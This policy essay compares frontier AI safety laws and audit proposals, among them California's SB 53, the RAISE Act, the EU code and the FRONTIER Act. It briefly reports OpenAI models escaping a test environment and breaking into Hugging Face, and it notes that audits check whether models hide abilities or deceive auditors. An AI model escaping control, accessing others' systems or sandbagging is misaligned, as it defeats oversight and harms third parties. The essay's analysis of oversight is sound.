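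Food nevertheless became safer. Salmonella in meat and poultry fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product, and illness from seven major bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer warned that these before-and-after figures did not control for other causes. Even mediocre plans may have helped, or the gains may have come from something else that changed at the same time.

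### How California's SB 53 works

California first considered a stricter law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required third-party audits, a way to shut models down and liability for catastrophic harm, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations. They based *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) on the principle of "trust but verify", and legislators drew on the report when writing *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

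Most of the duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten topics, including:

- how the company defines the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it tests for them;
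- which safeguards it applies to a model that reaches a threshold, and how it reviews them before release or extensive internal use;
- how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft;
- how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must arise in one of a few ways, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

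Suppose a company writes that a model is dangerous once it can guide a beginner through most steps of a risky laboratory procedure. It promises to block certain questions if a model reaches that point, and to have an outside team try to get around the block before release. Once the company has published this plan, skipping the outside test would violate SB 53, even though the law prescribes neither the threshold nor the safeguard.

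When the company releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe, as far as possible, what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the full text for five years. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Companies can submit these summaries and incident reports confidentially through the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

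Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their framework, but the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

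For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, P2 is small, and even smaller if violations are hard to detect. A public lawsuit could hurt the company much more by damaging its reputation, but probably only if customers or investors cared about the violation.

Legislators weakened SB 53 before they passed it. The July 2025 version required yearly third-party audits of whether companies followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The final law dropped the audits. The final changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from whistleblower protections, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature. Assessments of models used internally no longer had to be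 public. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General update the law's definitions by regulation, but under the final version the Department of Technology only recommends changes to legislators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### What happened in the first year

The most important test of SB 53's reporting rules came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The state said the break-in did not meet the law's threshold for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thought California had been wrong to give up SB 1047, his stricter earlier bill.

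SB 53's wording helps explain the result. Loss of control over a model, or unauthorised access to its weights, is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Actual harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage qualifies as catastrophic. A company must report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model can therefore break into another company's computers without triggering a report.

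This is a serious weakness in a system that depends on companies' own accounts. A regulator that does not run tests has few other ways to learn that a safeguard has failed, and it would learn more from near misses than from waiting for a rare disaster. California could fix the problem by widening the definition while keeping the rest of the approach.

Outsiders also see little of what the state receives. CalMatters (2025) reported that incident reports are exempt from public records requests and that the versions legislators get may contain redactions. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals once a year, but the first report is not due until 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Until then, the public can't tell how many incidents, if any, companies have reported.

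It is also hard to know whether companies follow their frameworks. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check this, which leaves the Attorney General to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and suspicion. The law's new whistleblower protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) traces this narrow definition to late amendments. An engineer who happened to see colleagues skip a test might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law would still protect one who reported a violation.

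*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026, gives a more favourable assessment. It argues that legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. In its view, SB 53 offers a way out of this dilemma because it makes companies produce evidence that can guide later laws. Weak initial rules are therefore tolerable as long as the state learns from them.

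Ziosi and colleagues still think California needs better evaluation and more information about serious incidents, and they want the state to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Their report is mainly a guide to implementing the law and does not measure whether the law has made models safer. Some people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports. Readers should know this because the question is how far to trust developers, but it does not discredit the report's arguments.

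### How New York and the EU differ

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows SB 53 closely. It also requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to supervise these companies, with the power to issue rules. The version that legislators first passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the state could have challenged a release as too dangerous even if the developer had followed its plan. Legislators dropped the ban in an agreement with Governor Kathy Hochul.

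The EU asks more of developers of the most capable models in the safety and security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories also write their own frameworks, but the code specifies the contents in much more detail.

Every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must define measurable levels of risk, explain which ones it considers acceptable, and proceed with a model only if the risk falls within them. It then sends the AI Office a report justifying this decision, normally by the time the model goes on sale. A signatory must also use independent evaluators, unless it can show that the model is at least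 as safe as one already assessed or it cannot find a suitable evaluator.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the framework | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The AI Office; the public gets a summary if this helps to limit the risks |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
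| Limit on risk | None, apart from the company's own thresholds | None, apart from the company's own thresholds | The company must judge the risk acceptable and justify this |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |

The EU's system gives the regulator a fuller account, because a company can tell an official things it would never publish. The American laws give the public more to read, so a competitor or an academic may notice a weak test that an overworked official misses.

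The code also defines incidents more broadly than SB 53 does. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt. Its wording comes much closer to covering the Hugging Face break-in. But the EU reportedly learned of the break-in from a blog post, so a broad duty to report does not ensure that the regulator is the first to hear of an incident.

### How the CMA supervised Google's Privacy Sandbox

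Britain tried a closer form of supervision with Google's Privacy Sandbox. Advertisers used third-party cookies to follow people between websites, and the CMA feared that removing them from Chrome would deprive rival advertising companies of data that Google could still collect through its own services. Google would also design the replacement tools those rivals would depend on.

In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google. The company promised to develop the tools according to agreed criteria, including their effects on privacy, competition in advertising, and publishers' and advertisers' income. It also promised not to design them to favour its own advertising business. Before removing the cookies, Google had to notify the CMA and wait at least 60 days so that the regulator could raise any remaining concerns.

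The monitoring trustee, supported by a technical expert, checked the internal controls at Google that the CMA could not observe from outside. Google and the CMA also published regular progress reports, and competitors could complain to the CMA if they thought a design disadvantaged them.

For the main test, Google turned off third-party cookies for about 1% of Chrome users from January 2024. The CMA had published guidance on how to run the experiment. Advertising companies could compare three randomly chosen groups of users: one with the old cookies, one with the new tools instead, and one with neither. The group with neither let them separate the harm of losing cookies from the benefit of the new tools. The CMA collected results from Google and from other companies, so it did not depend on Google's figures alone.

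Google never carried out its plan to remove cookies. In April 2024 it postponed the removal, partly to give the CMA time to review the results. In July it proposed to let users choose instead, and in April 2025 it decided to keep Chrome's existing cookie settings. The CMA concluded that its competition concerns no longer applied and released Google from the commitments in October 2025. Google then retired most of the Privacy Sandbox tools.

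The case is encouraging in some ways. The CMA lacked the staff to design a browser, but it influenced how a dominant company designed and tested one, and it kept the power to intervene before the irreversible step. But the CMA never had to decide whether the tools were good enough, and Google might have dropped the plan anyway because of technical problems and industry opposition. Google had also offered the commitments while under investigation. Without them, the CMA would have had to finish the investigation and impose its own remedy.

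### The regulator sets the test and the firm runs it

The CMA now depends less on such offers. When it orders tests under section 69 of the 2024 digital markets law, it can make a designated firm change its usual conduct for some users, which allows a proper experiment. A firm that refuses without a reasonable excuse can be fined up to 1% of its worldwide turnover, plus up to 5% of its daily turnover for each day of delay.

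The CMA could use this power to study AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Publishers complain that people who read a summary no longer click through to their websites. The CMA could order Google to hide the summaries from a random sample of British users for a month and report how often users with and without them clicked on publishers' links. Only Google could run this experiment, because it controls what its users see, but it would have no say in which question the test answers.

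This mixed form fixes one of the main weaknesses of firm-led audits because the company can no longer choose an easy test. The regulator also doesn't have to build a copy of the system. But the company still collects the data. It could exclude unusual users or define a click in a way that favours its own results, and the CMA would need staff who could notice. The regulator also has to know enough about the system to specify a useful test, and it often knows least about the problems that are most important to find.

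The power covers only part of the AI industry. According to the notes to the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, the CMA designates a firm for a particular digital activity after an investigation that should take nine months. If it gives no decision by the deadline, the law treats this as a decision not to designate. A frontier developer without lasting market power falls outside the regime, however dangerous its models are. None of the frontier laws described here gives a regulator quite the same power, although the European Commission can go further by evaluating a model itself.

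### When a firm follows a weak plan

The main objection is that a company can follow a bad plan perfectly. It could set its danger thresholds so high that no model would reach them for years, then publish the framework, run the tests, report the results truthfully and release each model without extra safeguards. Under SB 53, the Attorney General could sue if the framework left out one of the ten topics or if the company lied, but the law doesn't require thresholds to be low enough to keep people safe.

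SB 53 may reward vague plans, because a promise to use outside testers "where appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise of an outside test before every release. A company can also loosen its framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so the public might learn of a lower standard only after the company has released a model under it. Public criticism still restrains companies to some extent, since journalists and researchers can compare the old and new versions.

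Supporters can reply that this is a fault in one law. Legislators can set minimum contents for the plan, and many older programmes did so. Coglianese and Lazer contrast a Massachusetts law, which asked firms to evaluate "appropriate" ways to use fewer toxic chemicals, with a federal rule on chemical accidents, which listed eight situations that every set of operating instructions had to cover, from first start-up to emergency shutdown. Inspectors can enforce a list like that more easily. But too detailed a list removes the flexibility that was the reason for relying on firms' plans.

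A company's plan can address all ten topics that SB 53 requires and still set poor standards. The EU code comes closer to regulating substance, because it names the risks and requires the company to justify the level of risk it accepts. Signatories must also assess at least once a year whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, and send the assessment to the AI Office. A company will rarely find its own framework inadequate, so the usefulness of this duty depends on how willing the regulator is to disagree.

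The government could therefore judge the plan, either by approving it in advance, as Canada did for fish processors, or by checking it during later inspections, as the United States did. According to Coglianese and Lazer, early involvement is most useful where it is hard to say beforehand what makes a plan acceptable and where firms have a reason to hide what they know. Both conditions hold for frontier AI. The usual objection to advance approval, that it takes too many officials, is weaker when only a few companies are involved.

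Expertise is a harder problem. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every American meat plant, but they could only check whether a plant followed its plan, because few of them knew enough about microbes to judge the plan itself. Officials in its two largest inspection offices estimated that reviewing every plan in their area would take up to five more years. A regulator reviewing AI frameworks would have far fewer documents to read, but it might have to judge whether a test for a dangerous ability was good enough when specialists disagreed. To do that well, it would need many of the same skills as it would to run the tests.

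Alongside the plans, the department tested meat for Salmonella and E. coli and set limits on both. These tests could not have replaced the plans, because laboratories examined only a few samples and some meat had to leave the plant before the results came back. A similar combination could work for AI, with the developer doing most of the testing and the regulator repeating a few tests without warning to check the published results.

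California may soon add some of these elements. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The recommendations that followed in November call for baseline safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and wider incident reporting (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*). The state could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency.

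On 7 December state legislators introduced AB 1, which would rewrite SB 53. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that supports the bill, AB 1 would place outside evaluators inside the companies, strengthen enforcement, and lower the threshold for coverage from 10^26 computing operations to 10^25. Developers would still write their own frameworks, but the evaluators could also see closely whether those frameworks worked.

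## The case for independent auditors under public supervision

Some people who distrust companies' own assessments also doubt that a government laboratory could keep up with the industry, so they want independent auditors to do most of the checking. The state would approve the standards, supervise the auditors and punish companies that break the rules. AB 1, for example, would place evaluators inside AI companies, and these evaluators would work for neither the developer nor the regulator.

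Brundage and colleagues argue for publicly supervised independent auditors in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They think companies cannot credibly assess their own work, and governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed to examine every developer themselves. Private auditors, some of them non-profit, could examine developers instead. Few organisations know enough about model testing, computer security and corporate governance to audit a whole AI company, so a lead auditor would subcontract the parts it could not do well.

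The auditors would also need oversight, so the paper proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The new body, a non-profit, would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and people moving between auditing and the AI industry would have to wait before starting the new job. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to gain if auditing grows.

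Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, because an accurate finding about one system can give a false picture of the firm. An auditor might show that a public chatbot reliably refuses dangerous requests while the company's own researchers use a version with fewer safeguards. The company might also connect the chatbot to a new tool a week after the audit, or have poor security for its model weights even though its public service is well guarded. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment, so an audit of OpenAI's public products could easily have missed the danger.

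### Four levels of assurance

A three-week audit can't support the same conclusions as a three-year one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence a finding deserves.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor gets | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with some safeguards switched on or off; written statements from the company | Runs private tests for dangerous abilities; interviews key staff |
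| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; internal safety documents, records of decisions and of computing use; interviews across departments | Repeats some of the company's tests; checks whether the model is hiding its abilities |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; extensive continuous monitoring | Investigates any area of concern |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Looks for active attempts to deceive the auditor |

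Suppose a company says it ran 200 safety tests before releasing a model. At AAL-1, the auditor would mostly have to accept this claim, although they could run their own tests. At AAL-2, they would repeat some of the 200 tests, read the records of the release decision and ask the people involved how they made it. They would also compare statistical signatures to check that the model under audit is the one the public uses.

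AAL-1 and AAL-2 can reveal mistakes but are less likely to reveal fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year if someone invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible.

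This limits what private auditing can offer for now. Most companies probably make mistakes more often than they try to deceive, so an AAL-2 audit would still be useful. But someone worried mainly about dishonest developers would want an authority that can demand documents and prosecute people who falsify them. The proposals for public supervision differ mostly in how much of that power would back the auditor.

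### Licensing competing private regulators

An auditor normally checks a company against rules that someone else wrote. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that private bodies could write many of the rules too. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which developed an idea they first published in 2019, proposed that governments license competing private regulators and require AI companies to buy the services of one. The government would set the required outcomes, and the private regulators would work out how to achieve them.

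For example, a government might limit self-driving taxis to one serious injury per 10 million kilometres. One private regulator could require its clients to pass a simulated driving test, while another could monitor data from its clients' cars. Taxi companies would choose between the two schemes, so both regulators would have a reason to make theirs cheap and practical. If one regulator's clients exceeded the limit, the government would withdraw that regulator's licence.

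Without that last step, competition would reward whichever regulator was easiest on its clients. The government can take that step with taxis because it can count injuries. With frontier models, a careless regulator might look successful for years because nothing had gone badly wrong yet. The government would therefore have to judge the regulators' methods in advance, which takes much of the expertise the market was supposed to provide.

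California has adopted something similar to the licensing part. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), which can assess AI systems and models, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405 requires a state agency to create a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, unregistered auditors may not assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

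### How the FRONTIER Act divides developers

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors of this kind. The bill covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. All of them would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.

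| Developer | Revenue over the past three years | Spending on AI development over the past three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Compliance audit every year |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Compliance audit every year, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

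A company needs an auditor and a safety framework only if it meets both the revenue and the spending threshold. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on AI but sold less than $50 million worth of products would need neither, even if its unreleased models were among the most capable in the world. It would still have to report serious incidents, including those involving models it used only internally, and the government could restrict its models in an emergency.

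After that, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds by regulation and would have to consider doing so at least every two years. The official could not lower them, no matter how much algorithms improved.

Every large developer would write and publish a safety framework, much as SB 53 requires. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for its contents, which would make it harder for a company to comply by following a plan with little in it. Once a year, a third-party auditor would check whether the company had "substantially complied" with its framework. The auditor would describe any important departures from the framework and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff had enough authority to make colleagues follow it.

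The company would choose and pay this auditor, who would need relevant expertise but no licence. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. These rules would prevent open corruption, but a company could still replace a strict auditor with a friendlier one the following year.

The bill also defines incidents more broadly than California's SB 53 does. Loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was hurt, and the developer would have 72 hours to report it. The Hugging Face break-in, which SB 53's definition did not cover, would probably have qualified.

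### Judging whether the safeguards are good enough

A very large developer would also hire an IVO to judge whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. Under the FRONTIER Act's unusual standard, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large both are.

Suppose, for example, that a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion but might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the expected harm is $10 billion and the safeguards pass, but at 6% it is $60 billion and they fail. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to tell 1% from 6%. The standard would also accept more danger from a more useful model, although the people who benefit may not be the people at risk.

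The IVO would have to make this judgement repeatedly, and the bill sets a timetable for what follows:

1. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company can't soften the text before the government sees it.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing how it will carry out any recommended changes.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough.
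4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion. It must also publish the main findings and a redacted copy of the report.

The IVO would have seven days to file an extra report if it found that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held, for instance because a model had gained a new ability. The Under Secretary could also order an additional assessment at any time to check earlier findings or follow up on an incident. Both provisions respond to Brundage and colleagues' concern that an accurate audit can be out of date within days.

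The bill has an important gap. A developer could be fined for refusing to hire an IVO, withholding information or misrepresenting its response, but not simply because the IVO found its safeguards inadequate. The developer could answer every report on time, decline the most expensive recommendation and release the model. The government would then have to rely on publicity or use its emergency powers, which would require showing that the danger was imminent.

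### Access, redaction and loss of licence

IVOs could demand unredacted documents, interviews with staff, access to systems and any other information they reasonably needed. The bill does not specifically guarantee access to model weights, so a developer and its IVO might disagree about whether the IVO needed them. The developer could impose only narrow security rules to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. If the developer limited the assessment in any important way, the IVO would have to describe the limit in its report.

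Annual compliance auditors would work under tighter restrictions. The company could make them read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. These rules reduce the risk of leaks, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to compare one document with another or defend a critical finding later.

In the public version of an IVO's report, the company could redact trade secrets, security details, its methods of preventing risks, and material that might endanger public safety or national security. It would have to explain each kind of redaction. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could read the full text and the supporting material. If an official thought the company had redacted too much, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review the redactions. Journalists could not get the full report through a freedom of information request.

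The Under Secretary would license an IVO only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that its proposed methods were adequate. An applicant would have to explain which tests it would use, how it would update them and who would run them. As in Hadfield and Clark's proposal, IVOs could develop different methods, but the government would approve each method before an IVO used it.

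An IVO would lose its licence if it misled the government about its methods, failed to follow them in a way that seriously impaired its work, or became too close to the industry. It would also lose the licence if its methods became obsolete or if the models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. In that last case, it could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to apply. This exception gives an IVO a strong reason to record the problems it finds, but it might also lead a cautious IVO to recommend every safeguard it can think of so that it can later show it gave a warning.

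People harmed in a catastrophe would find it very hard to sue the IVO. They would need clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused a death or serious injury, and the bill's legal protection has no exception for property damage. Supporters of such protection can argue that no sensible firm would audit a frontier developer if one mistake could cost it billions. But fear of a lawsuit also makes auditors careful. Brundage and colleagues favour legal protection only for auditors who follow established good practice, and warn against leaving a gap in liability.

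### The emergency power over models

If an IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer couldn't avoid it by making small changes.

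The Secretary could issue a provisional order before completing the investigation, and in an urgent case without warning the company. The order would last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing, but the Secretary or a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary would conduct it. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional objections. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding based on the latest facts.

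These are strong powers for a single political appointee, but the company could see the information behind the order, the Secretary would have to prove the case at the hearing, and Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days. The bill would stop anyone else in the federal government, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that ignored an order could have to pay up to $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately broke it could go to prison for up to ten years.

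The bill is far from becoming law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five co-sponsors, three of them Democrats, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House referred it to two committees that day, and it was still in committee in September. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

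### Five plans compared

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The law firm Akerman explains that the auditors will determine whether developers follow their own protocols, and that the law leaves the public and others to judge whether those protocols are any good. In the FRONTIER Act's terms, Illinois requires a compliance audit but not an adequacy assessment.

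Anthropic has proposed its own federal law, and had been circulating a confidential draft in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary could stop a model before a judge examined the evidence. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough".

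The White House has so far relied on promises from AI companies. In late September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord set no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

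The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House has considered turning the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, auditors will probably need a clearer task.

California's AB 1 goes furthest in taking the choice of auditor away from the company. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign evaluators to work inside every company that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This threshold would cover even a laboratory with no sales. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and report serious incidents within 24 hours,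 or within one hour if lives were in immediate danger. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it.

The table compares the five plans. A dash marks missing detail.

| Plan | Status in December 2026 | Who chooses the auditor | Who licenses the auditor | What the auditor checks | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
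| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Federal bill | The developer | No licence needed | Whether the developer followed its framework | Federal officials; the public, with redactions |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Federal bill | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Whether the framework and safeguards reduce risk enough | Federal officials, in full; the public, with redactions |
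| Illinois SB 315 | State law | The developer | – | Whether the developer followed its framework | – |
| Anthropic's draft | Unofficial draft of a federal bill | – | No licence needed | – | – |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The company | No licence among the commitments | Not defined in the deadlines | No deadline for a report |
| Assure Act (AB 1) | State bill | The state | The state assigns evaluators | Large developers' handling of catastrophic risk | – |

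The federal and state plans could conflict, because the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning audits, transparency or incident reports about catastrophic risk. That would almost certainly block AB 1's evaluators if the federal bill passed first. Courts might have to decide whether the Illinois audits count as "new", since that state's law came earlier. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal rules by asking to receive the reports and then suing developers themselves.

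Mowshowitz notes that California's Attorney General and Department of Justice are formally sponsoring AB 1 and that the speaker of the state Assembly is a co-author. This support considerably improves the bill's chances of passing, but legislators may still change it as heavily as they changed SB 53.

### Are there enough qualified auditors?

NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, opposed the Illinois law because companies would face penalties of up to $3 million for failing to obtain a kind of audit that did not exist. Its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), given to legislators in May, was largely right that there were no recognised auditing standards, certified auditors or established methods for frontier models.

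Legislators can answer that auditors will not appear until someone has to hire them. Illinois gave the industry until January 2028. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire an IVO would begin no earlier than a year after the government licensed the first one able to take on work. This protects companies from an impossible demand, but the adequacy assessments would never start if no organisation qualified. If only one did, all the largest developers might have to share it.

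Only a handful of companies are likely to meet the thresholds of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, so a few good IVOs might be enough. But an IVO with three clients could hardly afford to lose one, which might make it reluctant to write a critical report. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether there were enough IVOs and whether they were independent. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they check. AB 1 would stop a company from picking its evaluator, though an evaluator who spends every day inside a company may come to share its views.

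### Can anyone audit against unsettled standards?

A lack of standards is harder to fix than a lack of staff. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, supports the aims of outside assessment but calls it an open technical and policy problem. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they want to know, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. NetChoice similarly argued that neither companies nor auditors could interpret legal terms such as "meaningful human oversight".

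This objection is much weaker against compliance audits. If a company has promised to let an outside team attack its safeguards before every release, an auditor can check whether it did so without deciding what makes a model safe. A vague promise is harder to audit, but the auditor can report that it is vague. Illinois can therefore begin with compliance audits while researchers improve the tests.

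Adequacy assessments need a standard, and the FRONTIER Act would set one and let each IVO propose its own methods for meeting it. Different methods could help researchers learn which ones work. But two IVOs might reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguards, and the developer could hire the more lenient one. The Under Secretary could limit this by setting strict minimum requirements for assessments, but the stricter they became, the more the government itself would need to know about testing frontier models.

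Technology companies also worry about having to meet several standards at once. According to Xinhua, the Business Software Alliance, another trade association, opposed California's two auditing laws because they would create a separate state system while national and international standards were still developing. So far the differences between states seem manageable. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions and requirements, apart from the audits in Illinois.

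### When an audit becomes a shield

A company can also use an audit to deflect criticism. On 31 December, a signatory of the White House accord could truthfully announce that it had hired an independent safety auditor. Many customers would find that reassuring, even if the auditor had not yet examined anything.

Some leading developers support compulsory audits. OpenAI backed both of California's auditing laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, as Xinhua reported. A company might want this because it takes the risks seriously, because it would rather face auditors than a government laboratory, or because a certificate would help it sell products. Outsiders can therefore infer little from its support about whether the audits would be strict.

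Clear reporting would make audits harder to misuse. If every report stated its assurance level, readers would know that an AAL-1 audit relied heavily on the company's own statements. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to describe their methods, what they reviewed and what the company withheld from them, and to certify that they left out nothing important. It would also forbid them from knowingly misrepresenting their findings. A company could still quote only the most flattering sentence in an advertisement, but journalists and competitors could read the rest of the report, except for the parts the company had redacted.

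## What each kind of audit can and cannot detect

How far a regulator can rely on firm-led audits depends on what auditors can learn from records and how much more they would learn by testing a system or looking inside it. A regulator could leave the testing to the company and review the results if the developer's documents revealed everything important, but someone outside the company has to examine the model if serious dangers do not appear in those documents.

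### What an auditor can learn from records

Some failures are visible only in the developer's records. If a developer has promised to let an outside team attack every new model before release, a governance auditor can compare the date of the team's report with the release date, read any messages in which the team asked for more time, and find out who approved the release. The records may also cover near misses that no customer noticed and models that only the company's staff can use.

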